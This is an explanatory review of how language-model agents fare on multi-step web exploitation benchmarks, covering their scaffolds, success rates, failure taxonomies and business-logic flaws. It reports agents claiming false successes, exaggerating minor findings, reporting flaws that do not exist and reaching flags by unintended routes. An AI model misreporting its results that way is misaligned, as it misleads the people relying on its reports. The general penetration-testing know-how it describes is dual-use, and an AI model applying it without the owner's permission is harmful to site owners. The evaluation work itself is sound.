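# Where Language-Model Agents Succeed and Fail at Multi-Step Web Exploitation

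## What a multi-step web exploitation task demands of a model

Web exploitation means using a flaw in a web application to reach data or functions that the owner meant to keep closed. Penetration testers do this with the owner's permission so that the owner can repair the flaw before someone else finds it. In recent years, researchers have tried giving this work to language models. The model acts as an agent, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. To measure how far agents get, researchers use challenges, which are deliberately vulnerable applications that run in isolation. Each contains a flag, a secret string that an agent can reach only by exploiting the flaw, and producing it counts as proof of success.

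In a multi-step challenge, no single request is enough because each step needs something that an earlier step produced. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) divides the human tester's work into reconnaissance (gathering information), enumeration (listing the services and possible ways in), exploitation (gaining access) and post-exploitation (widening that access). Testers look broadly first, then follow promising leads in depth. Throughout, they have to decide which leads are worth pursuing and when to drop them.

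### Requests, responses and logins

A web application is a program on a server that people usually reach through a browser. The browser sends a request containing an address and sometimes data, such as text a user typed into a form. The server runs its code, often consults a database, and sends back a response. The response has a numerical status code, short labelled fields called headers, and a body, which is usually the page itself. Codes in the 200s mean the server handled the request, and codes in the 300s redirect the browser to another address. A 404 means the server found nothing at the address, and a 403 means it understood the request but refused it.

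HTTP status codes give an agent limited information about what happened. According to MDN Web Docs' *403 Forbidden*, a server owner may send 404 instead of 403 to hide a page's existence, so a 404 can mean that the page exists but the agent isn't allowed to see it. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Building Protocols with HTTP* also advises developers to put application-specific meaning in a message's content and headers rather than in its status code. A failed login can therefore return a 200 with an error message in the page, and an agent that checks only the code will mistake it for a success.

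Logins add a complication because HTTP, the protocol that carries these messages, is stateless. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2021) defines it this way, and it means that nothing in the protocol connects a request to the one before it. The server therefore needs another way to recognise a user who signs in and then asks for a second page. MDN Web Docs' *Using HTTP cookies* describes the usual solution. After checking the user's name and password, the server replies with a cookie, a small piece of data that contains a session identifier. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests. The server checks the identifier each time, and once the session has lapsed, the user gets a generic page or is asked to sign in again.

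Some applications use a token for the same purpose, which the server issues and the client includes in every later request. A session cookie points to a record that the server keeps, whereas a token often holds all the information the server needs to check the request, according to course material from Aalto University. A browser handles cookies automatically, so a human tester doesn't have to manage them. An agent that sends requests from a command line often has to save the cookie or token and attach it again at each step.

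### Seven classes of flaw

A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with the same cause. The definition of broken access control below follows *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The definitions of injection and server-side request forgery follow a tutorial page, *A1- Injection*, and CVE Insight's *CWE-918*, which reproduces MITRE's wording, respectively.

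- *Injection*: the application passes untrusted data to an interpreter, such as a database engine, as part of a command or query, and the interpreter executes the data as instructions.
- *Blind injection*: the same flaw exists, but the response never displays the result, so the attacker has to infer it piece by piece from indirect signs.
- *Broken access control*: the application fails to restrict a resource, or restricts it incorrectly, so that somebody without authorisation can reach it.
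- *Cross-site scripting*: the application places untrusted input in a page in such a way that another user's browser runs it as code.
- *Server-side request forgery*: the server fetches an address that a user supplied without making sure that the request goes to the expected destination.
- *Race condition*: the outcome depends on the timing of operations that overlap, and an attacker can arrange the overlap.
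- *Business-logic flaw*: the rules of the application's workflow permit an abuse even though each request is technically valid.

These classes make different demands on a model. An injection flaw often produces an error message or an odd result, which a model that has read many descriptions of such flaws can match to a known pattern. A business-logic flaw gives no comparable sign, so the model has to work out how the workflow is meant to operate (for example, that a customer should use a voucher only once) and then notice that nothing enforces the rule. Blind injection requires the model to persist through many nearly identical requests and keep exact track of the results. Other classes require particular tools or capabilities. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) notes that cross-site scripting requires a browser that renders the page and runs its scripts,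 and that race conditions require concurrent or carefully synchronised actions.

### The agent loop and the software around it

Bouchari and colleagues describe the basic cycle as thought, action and observation. The model first reasons in writing about the situation, then issues an action, such as a command that requests a page. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the output as an observation, which the model uses in its next round of reasoning.

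A language model retains nothing on its own from one call to the next, so the software keeps a running text, which Bouchari and colleagues call a scratchpad. It adds each thought, action and observation to the scratchpad and gives the model the whole text at every turn. The scratchpad has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and a few dozen web pages can fill a good part of that window. In their agents, the model summarises its earlier findings when the scratchpad grows too long. If the summary leaves out a password, the agent has to find it again before it can use it.

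The scaffold is all the software around the model, including its tools, prompts, memory and any division into roles. Scaffolds vary a good deal. Bouchari and colleagues give the model one tool for running terminal commands and another for running Python programs, and require a stated reason with every call. In their simplest design, a single executor does everything. A more elaborate design adds a planner, which explores the application and drafts an attack plan, and an evaluator, which scores each proposed action before the executor carries it out and can send it back for revision. Other researchers test agents that click and type on the screen as a person would.

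Every attempt also has a step budget, a limit on the number of actions or the total cost, so the model has to consider how much of the budget each choice will use. Bouchari and colleagues allow fifty iterations. Each attempt leaves a trace, the full record of the model's stated reasons, its actions and their results, which researchers can read to find where the attempt went wrong.

### The task in formal terms

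*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of web challenges for agents that work through the screen. It describes each attempt as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions by somebody who cannot see the whole situation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The *HackWorld* version has six parts.

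| Symbol | Name | What it stands for in a web challenge |
|---|---|---|
| S | state space | every condition the application can be in: its files, database, accounts and open sessions |
| O | observation space | what the agent can see: the written task and a picture of the screen |
| A | action space | what the agent can do: click, type, submit a flag |
| T | transition function | the rule that takes a state and an action to the next state |
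| R | reward function | the score: 1 for the correct flag, 0 for anything else |
| F | flag validation function | the check that compares a submitted string with the true flag |

At step t, the application is in state sₜ and the agent receives an observation oₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ, which moves the application to state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and then receives oₜ₊₁. This repeats until the agent submits a flag, stops on its own, or reaches the step limit, which is thirty in the standard setting. The flag check allows a difference of up to five characters because models sometimes misread text in screenshots.

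HackWorld takes this scheme from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a general test of computer use, but scores agents differently. *OSWorld* lets R take any value from 0 to 1, so an agent can earn partial credit, and it also rewards an agent that correctly declares a task infeasible. In HackWorld, an agent that completes four steps out of five scores the same as one that never gets past the front page, and giving up earns no reward. Submitting a flag ends the attempt, so a wrong guess is final.

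The agent sees only the part of the hidden state s that a page displays. It also does not know the transition function T, which the application's code determines, flaw included. Exploiting a flaw means finding a transition that the owner never intended.

One observation does not determine the hidden state, so a sound choice has to rest on the whole history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). An ideal reasoner would use that history to assign a probability to each possible state and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every response. A language model ordinarily doesn't track these probabilities and relies instead on the text in its context window. This is why "state" in discussions of agents also means, more practically, whatever the agent must remember for the next step to work, such as logins, tokens, findings and a list of what it has already tried.

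### An invented example in five steps

Suppose a challenge imitates the booking site of a small training company. The agent receives the address of the front page and an instruction to find the flag.

The first step is to find an exposed document, a staff handover note in a public folder. Halfway down, the note gives the name and password of a test account and the address of an internal report page. The agent must notice these two lines among several hundred others and remember both exactly. It must also decide whether to try the report page at once, which might return a 404, or keep looking. An agent that fixes on the login form from the start and spends its budget guessing passwords fails without ever opening the folder. Deng and colleagues call this error premature commitment.

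The agent next signs in to the account, and the server responds with a redirect and a cookie. A redirect can follow a successful login, but it can also send a visitor back to the login form, so the agent has to check whether the page where it lands treats it as a signed-in user. It must then keep the cookie for later requests and decide whether such a modest account is worth exploring. The fatal error at this point is to mistake the redirect for a refusal and discard a working password.

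The account has a page for connecting other software to the site, and this page issues a token. Nothing on the page looks like a flaw, but the agent must notice that the token may open parts of the site that the cookie does not. It must then remember both credentials and what each is for, and decide where to try the token. If twenty pages of output have accumulated by then and the scaffold condenses the record, the summary may omit the token. Deng and colleagues call errors of this kind, in which an agent loses credentials before using them, context forgetting.

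The protected page is the report page that returned 404 at the beginning. The agent must remember that address, notice that it now has a token it lacked then, and repeat the failed request with the token. Repeating the request is reasonable because the 404 was only weak evidence that the page doesn't exist. If, to use made-up numbers, the handover note made it 80% likely that the page exists, and a protected page returns 404 half the time because some owners hide such pages, while a missing page always does, then the probability that the page exists after the 404 is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1), or about 67%. An agent that ruled the page out after the 404 would lose its best lead. The page opens with the token because the server checks that the token is valid but not whether its holder may see reports, a flaw called broken access control. MITRE advises developers to enforce access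 on the server for every page so that nobody can get in by simply requesting the address.

In the last step, the agent must identify the flag. The report page displays two long strings, one of which is the report's serial number. The agent must compare them with the format given in the task description, remember that opening a protected page was not the goal, and decide which string to submit or whether to look further. It may report a false success here, claiming that the attempt worked when it did not.

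Neither the exposed note nor the missing check would have been enough alone. MITRE calls such a combination a chain, meaning a set of weaknesses that must be reachable one after another to produce an exploitable vulnerability. If an agent has a 0.9 probability of getting each of five steps right, and the steps are independent, it completes all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At 0.8 per step, the probability is about 0.33. Agents can improve these odds by retrying a step, but only if they recognise that it failed.

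### Why the task suits the study of reasoning

Many tests of a model's reasoning supply all the relevant facts in the question, but in a web challenge the agent has to act to obtain them, and each one uses part of its budget. Ren and colleagues contrast their challenges with earlier tests of computer use, which typically encourage an agent to follow a fixed sequence of operations. Their challenges have no predefined solution path. The agent explores, gathers information and tests hypotheses, and once it has enough evidence it can often retrieve the flag in a few steps. Most of the work is therefore investigation, with feedback as ambiguous as the 404 in the example. The final result is unambiguous because the flag either matches or doesn't, so no judge has to evaluate the agent's prose.

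Deng and colleagues observe that designers build benchmark challenges to be solvable by a single attack path, whereas a real system may have no exploitable flaw or may require searching a much larger attack surface. An agent attempting a benchmark challenge can therefore assume that a path exists without knowing what it is. This assumption affects the decision to persist or stop, because a tester facing a real system must consider that there may be nothing to find. Deng and colleagues accordingly treat benchmark results as measures of specific technical capabilities, not as predictions of real-world performance.

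A missing flag shows that the attempt failed, but not why. The model may have overlooked the flaw, lost a token, given up early or had no browser to work with. Researchers have to read the trace to find out, and the reasons a model states there are only indirect evidence of what produced its choices.

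## The experiments, their scores and how failures are counted

In five experiments on web exploitation, the best success rates range from 11% to 91%. Part of that spread reflects progress in the models, since about a year and a half separates the oldest from the newest. Much of it comes from differences in how hard the challenges are, how many actions and attempts an agent gets, what it knows at the start, and what counts as a success.

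### Five experiments

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 real, critical flaws in open-source web applications. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the numbering system for publicly known flaws.) The flaws come from a US government database and were all published over six weeks in 2024. The researchers rebuilt each application in isolation. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight results, such as copying a secret database table or logging in as the administrator, rather than by finding a flag. An automatic grader checks the outcome.

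The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. They had thirty iterations per attempt and up to five attempts per flaw. The best score was 13% of the 40 flaws, or about five, when agents were given only the application and the list of goals, and 25% when they were also given the public description of the flaw. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the score with a description, but the results section and the conclusion both give it as the score without one.) One general-purpose scaffold, AutoGPT, did better without the description because it then found easier flaws in the same applications.

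HackWorld, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests agents that work through the screen on 36 challenges from public security competitions held between 2013 and 2023. Six models attempted the challenges on a machine with more than twenty security tools, with a standard limit of thirty steps. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four challenges (11%), and six when allowed a hundred steps. Two open models solved none. Ren and colleagues conclude that newer models do not necessarily do better, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat both Claude 4 models. However, it solved only two more challenges than Claude 4 Opus when both worked from plain screenshots, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

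The results were very different in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint report by the cloud security company Wiz Research and the AI evaluation firm Irregular. They modelled ten challenges on real incidents and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models solved the same nine. The expected cost of a success, including failed runs, was under a dollar for six challenges and between one and ten dollars for the other three. The models used Irregular's own scaffold, which the company had optimised for this kind of challenge. Wiz Research and Irregular call the results a snapshot of mid-to-late 2025 and say later models have gone further.

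Two more experiments take their challenges from the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 web challenges from the security company XBOW. Bouchari and colleagues chose 30 of them (ten easy, sixteen medium and four hard), covering 14 vulnerability classes. With GPT-5, each of their three scaffolds solved 19 of the 30 at least once in three runs. With the older GPT-4.1, the simplest scaffold solved nine. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also solved 19, with one run per challenge.

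Deng and colleagues used all 104 XBOW challenges. They started from 28 published systems for automated penetration testing, found ten that met their criteria, and ran five of these with four models, counting the best of three trials. The five systems solved 27% to 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The same systems also attempted 13 machines from public training platforms, which an agent had to take over completely, and GOAD, a simulated company network of five Windows hosts. These last two benchmarks go well beyond web exploitation, which affects the failure counts below.

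Deng and colleagues then built their own system, PentestGPT v2, and tested it with newer models. With Claude Opus 4.5 in extended reasoning mode, it solved 91% of the XBOW challenges, while the best earlier system solved 61% in the same round of tests. The paper's introduction gives 91% as the peak and 89% as the mean, but the caption of the results table gives 91% as a mean. A larger concern is that they designed the system after studying failures on these same benchmarks. They tuned its settings on other machines and kept published solutions out of its reference material, but an independent test on new challenges would be stronger evidence.

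| Experiment | Challenges | Models | Attempts counted | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 40 real flaws | GPT-4o | up to five | 13%, or 25% with a description |
| Ren and colleagues | 36 from competitions | six, up to Claude 4 | thirty steps each | 11% |
| Wiz Research and Irregular | 10 based on incidents | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | several | 9 of 10 |
| Bouchari and colleagues | 30 from XBOW | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | three (one for Claude Code) | 19 of 30 |
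| Deng and colleagues, earlier systems | 104 from XBOW | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | best of three | 49% |
| Deng and colleagues, own system | 104 from XBOW | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | three | 91% |

None of the five experiments tested a model released in 2026, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do, and failures that were common in them may now be rare. XBOW can measure little further improvement, because a score of 91% leaves only nine or ten challenges unsolved.

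Small challenge sets also make the scores less certain. If the 30 challenges in the study by Bouchari and colleagues were a random sample from a larger pool, 19 successes would be consistent with a true success rate between about 46% and 78%. Nine successes in ten challenges would be consistent with a rate between 60% and 98%.

### One attempt, several attempts and reliability

A model's output varies from run to run, even at its least random settings, so one attempt is weak evidence of whether the model can solve a challenge. Researchers therefore repeat the attempts and can summarise the results in more than one way.

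Pass@1 is the share of challenges that an agent solves in one attempt, usually averaged over repeated runs. Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. If an agent solves a challenge with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Reliability is the share of challenges that the agent solves every time.

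Wiz Research and Irregular count nine challenges as solved, but in three of them the models found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. At a 30% success rate, five attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one success, and at 60%, four attempts have a 97% chance. They count these challenges as solved because a run costs about two dollars and an attacker can try again. That is a sensible way to measure a threat, but someone who wants to know whether the model reasons well also needs to consider the runs that failed.

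Bouchari and colleagues ran each scaffold three times on each of the 30 challenges, or 90 runs per scaffold, and reported how often the successes repeated. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for GPT-5. The executor alone is the agent without an evaluator or planner.

| Scaffold | Solved once | Solved twice | Solved all three times | Successful runs | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Reliability |
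|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 5 | 2 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| Executor and evaluator | 2 | 3 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 56% | 63% | 47% |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 1 | 2 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 59% | 63% | 53% |

The plain agent's score is 63%, 50% or 40%, depending on the metric. The scaffolds look equally good on pass@3 alone.

The plain agent failed in 45 runs, 33 of them on the eleven challenges it never solved and twelve on challenges it solved in another run. Adding the planner and evaluator made the agent more reliable on challenges it could already solve, reducing those failures from twelve to four, but the number of challenges it never solved stayed at eleven.

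This pattern explains why extra attempts helped less than one might expect. If all thirty challenges had been equally hard, a pass@1 of 50% would have given a pass@3 of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Pass@3 was actually 63% because most challenges were either almost certain to be solved or apparently out of reach. Three runs are too few to be sure that a challenge is out of reach, since an agent with a 30% chance of solving it would fail all three about a third of the time.

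Comparisons between studies have to account for the number of attempts. Claude Code's 19 successes came from one run per challenge, so they should be compared with the other scaffolds' pass@1 scores of 50% to 59%. The 40% to 49% that Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 is a best-of-three score and should be compared with the 63%. Both figures are for the same model on challenges from the same benchmark, and the remaining gap may come from the scaffolds or from the choice of 30 challenges out of 104. Neither study can separate these two explanations.

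Pass@k also requires a way to tell which of the k attempts worked. This is trivial when the task has a flag, but on a real system, a tester who runs an agent five times may get five reports of success and have to check them all.

### How researchers turn traces into failure types

To explain why agents failed, Deng and colleagues read the traces of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each of the five earlier systems, and assigned each failure to a category. Two researchers did this independently using open coding, developing the categories as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

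They settled on two main types of failure, each defined by what a reader can see in the trace. In a capability gap (Type A), the agent states a correct approach but fails to carry it out, for example because it lacks a tool or writes a malformed command. In a complexity barrier (Type B), the agent has already used its tools successfully and evidently has the knowledge, but goes wrong in choosing among the possible steps.

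| Failure type | Share of 200 failed traces |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread tool output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Complexity barriers** | **58%** |
| Context forgetting: losing earlier findings | 18% |
| Premature commitment: pursuing one path too early | 16% |
| Exploration–exploitation imbalance: gathering information without acting on it | 12% |
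| Multi-step chain failures: completing stages without joining them | 12% |

The 58% in the overall split depends on how many traces came from XBOW and how many from the GOAD network, so it should not be read as a fact about web exploitation. Deng and colleagues attribute 68% of failures on XBOW, where a solution typically takes one to three steps, to capability gaps. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten chained steps, they attribute 79% to complexity barriers.

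Deng and colleagues describe their sampling as proportional across benchmarks, but it cannot have been proportional to the number of targets. XBOW supplies 104 of the 122 targets, or 85%. If it had also supplied 85% of the traces, capability gaps on XBOW alone would have made up 0.85 × 0.68, or 58%, of all failures, but the reported total for capability gaps is 42%. XBOW's share of the sample was therefore at most 0.42 / 0.68, or about 62%. For short web challenges, the better estimate from this study is that missing tools and knowledge account for roughly two in three failures, and complexity barriers grow as the chain gets longer.

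Ren and colleagues name eight common failure modes in HackWorld:

1. Agents choose tools badly and make little use of the output.
2. They recover poorly from routine errors, such as a missing page or a refusal.
3. They search for pages and directories unsystematically, or find something and don't follow it up.
4. They draw up an incomplete list of the services running on the target.
5. They fail to get past a login, or lose the session afterwards.
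6. They mistake one kind of service for another.
7. They test for database injection superficially, without a clear standard for what would confirm it.
8. When uncertain, they repeat ineffective actions in a loop.

Their discussion gives no frequencies for these modes, so readers can't infer from the order of the list which matters most. The modes also overlap. For example, an agent that loses its session, encounters a refusal and then repeats the same request shows three of them. Zhu and colleagues also list five modes without counts, including insufficient exploration and misuse of tools.

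Bouchari and colleagues first solved all 30 challenges by hand, so they knew the correct steps and could locate where an agent departed from them. Their planner identified the flaw in 23 challenges and missed it in seven. Of the 23, four failed in execution. The seven misses are hard to classify under the scheme of Deng and colleagues, because an agent that misses the flaw has not output a correct approach, as a capability gap requires, and may not have had adequate knowledge, as a complexity barrier requires. A coder could attribute a miss to missing knowledge or to a failed search, and the choice would change the percentages.

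### The review of 111 studies

A much broader review, by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. The researchers found the studies in two large computing databases and a preprint archive. They sorted the evidence by seven stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access once gained), and added one layer for decision-making and another for the evaluation of defences.

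The reviewers mainly conclude that agents handle single stages better than the transitions between them. Agents lose track of credentials, sessions and permissions, or keep using expired information. They accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, recover poorly when an action fails, and pass their errors on to other tools and agents. The reviewers cite PentestEval, a benchmark on which the full sequence of stages succeeded 31% of the time.

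The review covers enough work that these failures are unlikely to be specific to one scaffold or laboratory. It is weaker as a source of numbers, because a failure that appears in many papers may still be rare within each, and most of the 111 studies concern networks and whole machines as well as web applications. Help Net Security reports that the reviewers used ChatGPT to help find and screen studies and extract data, while people checked the work and made every final decision. The reviewers did not keep their exact search queries, the number of results from each source, or full records of exclusions and of disagreements between reviewers, so another team could not repeat the selection or find out what it left out.

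The reviewers also created a five-level maturity scale for autonomous agents but chose not to rate any existing system on it. That seems prudent, given that most of the evidence comes from laboratories and practice targets.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Labelling traces by hand requires judgement. When two people discuss a disputed trace until they agree, the final label no longer shows that the case was doubtful. Their rate of agreement before discussion is more useful, and it will be low if the taxonomy's categories aren't clearly separated. Even if every label is right, a share of 58% in a sample of 200 traces has a sampling margin of about seven percentage points either way.

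One trace can also contain several causes of failure, which is a harder problem. Suppose an agent on the booking site from the previous section loses the token, then uses the wrong syntax in a search for another way in, and finally runs out of steps in a loop. A coder will record context forgetting if they look for the earliest error, but something else if they look for the last obstacle. The percentages for the six subtypes in the table by Deng and colleagues add up to exactly 100%, so each trace has a single label and the count leaves out secondary causes.

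Deng and colleagues tried to check their labels by experiment. They gave one of the five systems, the original PentestGPT, documentation for tools that it had lacked, and its XBOW score with GPT-4o rose from 27% to 38%. The rise supports the idea that some failures come from missing knowledge of tools. But it eliminated only about 15% of the agent's failures, whereas the labels classed 68% of XBOW failures as fixable with better tooling. The two numbers needn't match, because documentation is only part of tooling and the 68% covers all five systems. Still, one would expect a gap of this size if many traces had a second problem that remained after the first was fixed.

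Deng and colleagues state that a mechanism for estimating difficulty cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability gaps unchanged. This makes sense only if the 27% is a share of the original failures, because if both rates were shares of the remaining failures, one could not fall without the other rising. On this reading, 42 capability gaps and 27 complexity barriers remain out of every 100 original failures.

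Faulty challenges that nobody can solve can also distort the results. In three of the five experiments, people confirmed that the challenges could be solved. Zhu and colleagues reproduced a working exploit for every flaw, each of which took 5 to 24 hours to set up and complete. An experienced penetration tester solved every challenge for Wiz Research and Irregular, and Bouchari and colleagues solved theirs themselves. The 91% score on XBOW as a whole implies that at least nine in ten of its challenges work.

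A challenge that a person can solve may still be impossible for a particular agent. Bouchari and colleagues included three cross-site scripting challenges that their agents could not complete because they had no browser. These count as failures, although better reasoning would not have solved them. Some recorded failures may also be grading errors. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader recognises only the eight predefined results and may miss a genuine exploit that produces a different one.

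Models may also have read the solutions to public benchmarks in training. HackWorld's challenges are old and have published solutions. To limit this risk, XBOW's developers have released no official solutions, but other people can still post theirs. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 81 papers, reports that the developers of CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark, detected 71 cases of memorisation and that success fell by 29% once they removed these cases.

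Memorisation could have inflated XBOW's 91%, but it cannot explain a score as low as HackWorld's 11%. It can also bias the failure counts, because agents tend to solve the challenges that the model has memorised, which leaves a disproportionate number of unfamiliar problems among the failed traces. Agents also sometimes reach a flag by a route that the designers did not intend, which inflates scores.

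He and colleagues conclude from their survey of the literature that a pass-or-fail score cannot distinguish genuine ability from adaptation to a particular test, and that challenges of this kind tend to overestimate what agents can do on real systems. (Gelei Deng, who co-wrote the survey, is also lead author of the study of 200 traces, so the two are not fully independent.) The flag may contribute to the overestimate. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that a clear goal keeps agents working after partial progress. Without one, their agents exaggerated minor findings and reported more flaws that did not exist. When the agents had to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges, instead of one named site, they no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

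Evidence from live systems is scarce. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested seven agent systems and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 hosts. The agents had advantages in systematic enumeration and in cost. Some versions of the researchers' own system cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents also reported more false positives and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. The network was much broader than a web challenge, so these results can't be used as a web exploitation score. They do confirm that agents outside the laboratory have trouble judging whether they have succeeded when there is no flag to check.

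## Recognising the flaw: familiar patterns and application-specific rules

An agent without a hypothesis about an application's flaw can only try things at random, so much depends on how it forms one from the application's first few responses. One common way is to identify the software, then recall the flaws that software of that kind tends to have.

In a challenge modelled on an incident at a bank, Wiz Research and Irregular saw an agent identify a site's framework, the ready-made software it ran on, from an ordinary "not found" page. The page didn't name the product, but the agent recognised it from the timestamp's format and the structure of the error message. It then went straight to a diagnostic function that owners of such sites sometimes leave exposed, and found the flag in six steps.

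A clue like this is strong evidence because it is common on sites that use the framework and rare elsewhere. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of sites use the framework, and that 90% of those sites and 1% of others produce error pages in this form. Seeing one such page then raises the probability that a site uses the framework from 10% to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 91%.

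Language models are well suited to using such clues. A framework's default error page looks much the same on every site that uses it, and manuals, forum posts and write-ups of old breaches describe the framework's usual misconfigurations. A model trained on this material can identify the framework from the page and recall those misconfigurations, whereas a human tester who hadn't seen the page before would have to look it up.

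A second success in the same experiment required more than matching a single familiar pattern. The task was to get past the login of a platform for building applications and reach an internal chat page. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the platform's public developer documentation, which led it to a function for creating an application. That function returned a session token, which gave the agent access to the protected page. The attempt took 23 steps. Wiz Research and Irregular present it as multi-step reasoning, which seems fair because the agent had to connect the parts. They also point out that the target was clearly defined and the platform well documented, so the agent had a written description of what each part did.

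### How often agents name the right flaw

Bouchari and colleagues measured recognition separately from exploitation by comparing the flaw named in the planner's attack plan with the one they had found by hand. The planner was right in 23 of 30 challenges, and the agent solved 19 of those 23, so the overall success rate is the product of two rates:

P(solved) = P(recognised) × P(solved given recognised) = 23/30 × 19/23 = 0.77 × 0.83 = 0.63

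The agent solved none of the seven challenges whose flaw the planner missed.

Bouchari and colleagues call recognition the primary bottleneck because it accounts for seven of the eleven failures and because missing the flaw rules out every later step. But the gap between recognition and execution is smaller than that phrase suggests. If the planner had recognised every flaw and the executor had kept its 83% success rate, the agent would have solved about 25 challenges, six more than it did. With the same planner and a perfect executor, it would have solved 23, or four more.

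Their case looks better when we account for the agent's lack of a browser. The three cross-site scripting challenges that required one all count as recognised but unsolved. Without them, the agent solved 19 of the 20 challenges it recognised. However, the seven missed flaws may be harder to exploit as well as harder to spot, in which case the estimate of six extra successes is too high.

Recognising the flaw may matter less outside short web challenges, and an agent that identifies it doesn't always choose the right next step. *PentestEval* (2025) tested nine models on the separate stages of a penetration test, and they averaged only about 0.25 on choosing an attack and about the same on writing the exploit. Part of the contrast with the other study may come from the method, since *PentestEval* scores writing and revising an exploit as separate tasks, whereas the other study's executor could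 revise its work for up to fifty iterations.

### Flaws that depend on the owner's rules

Bouchari and colleagues found that their agents and Claude Code consistently missed business-logic flaws. The agents looked for injection points and misconfigurations instead of working out how the application was supposed to behave.

An invented shop illustrates the difficulty. It gives customers points for each purchase, lets them exchange points for gift vouchers, and refunds returned goods. A customer buys a coat, earns 500 points, exchanges them for a voucher, and then returns the coat for a full refund. The voucher remains valid, and the customer can repeat this the next day. The shop's own pages would send each of these requests, and each response indicates success.

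An agent that looks for technical faults will enter odd characters in the search box and the order form, see that the shop handles them properly, and move on. To find the flaw, it has to assume that customers should earn points only on purchases they keep, and so realise that a refund should cancel the points. It then has to carry out the steps in the right order and check the voucher at the end.

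Even a complete demonstration leaves some doubt about whether there is a flaw, because the shop may let customers keep their points as a gesture of goodwill, and the responses would be identical. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) makes the same point about transactions that seem to bypass an access check but that the owner may intend under conditions an outsider can't see. In a challenge, obtaining the flag confirms the flaw, but on a real site this takes somebody who knows the owner's policy.

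The formal description of the task helps explain why these flaws differ from the rest. Let P be the set of transitions that the owner permits. A flaw is a transition that the function T makes possible but P excludes. An agent can explore T by sending requests, but it can't read P from the responses. This hardly matters for database injection, because practically no owner wants visitors to run their own database commands, and a model can learn that part of P from other sites. The rule about points is specific to the shop, so the agent has to infer it from the application and from general knowledge of how shops work.

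### A benchmark of real business-logic flaws

The most detailed evidence comes from Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?* They rebuilt 132 business-logic flaws that open-source maintainers had disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. They removed product names and other identifying details from each application and attached a hidden monitor that detects whether the forbidden effect occurs. Six agents each had one attempt with only the running application and another with its source code as well, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5.

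The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, found the flaw in 23% of attempts. The six agents averaged 15%, and 69 of the 132 flaws were not found by any agent.

Yang and colleagues then classified all 1,353 failed attempts. In the largest group, 35%, the agent failed to infer the rule, meaning it never worked out who should be denied which operation on which object. This share was 59% for the best agent and 28% for Kimi K2.6, one of the two weakest. More than half of Kimi K2.6's failures came from poor control of its own tests. This suggests that as agents get better at running tests, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from not knowing what to test. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit the pattern, since half of its failures came from pursuing the wrong thing. On an online course platform, it pursued exposed installation files and never checked whether a coordinator could read another group's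 data. Bouchari and colleagues had described the same behaviour in older models.

One of the simplest flaws in the collection shows that the difficulty has little to do with technique. On a code-hosting platform, a collaborator with read-only rights could obtain a release its owner had not yet published by sending a single ordinary request. Only four of twelve attempts succeeded. Without the source code, GPT-5.4 reported four other genuine defects but never identified that the release was unpublished or that this user shouldn't have it. Claude Opus 4.8, also without the source code, worked out the rule.

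In another case, the agents had the relevant facts but did not connect them. They noticed that an identity-management system let one user act on behalf of another, and they found an account that the administrator had disabled. In twelve attempts, they never tested whether someone could act as the disabled user.

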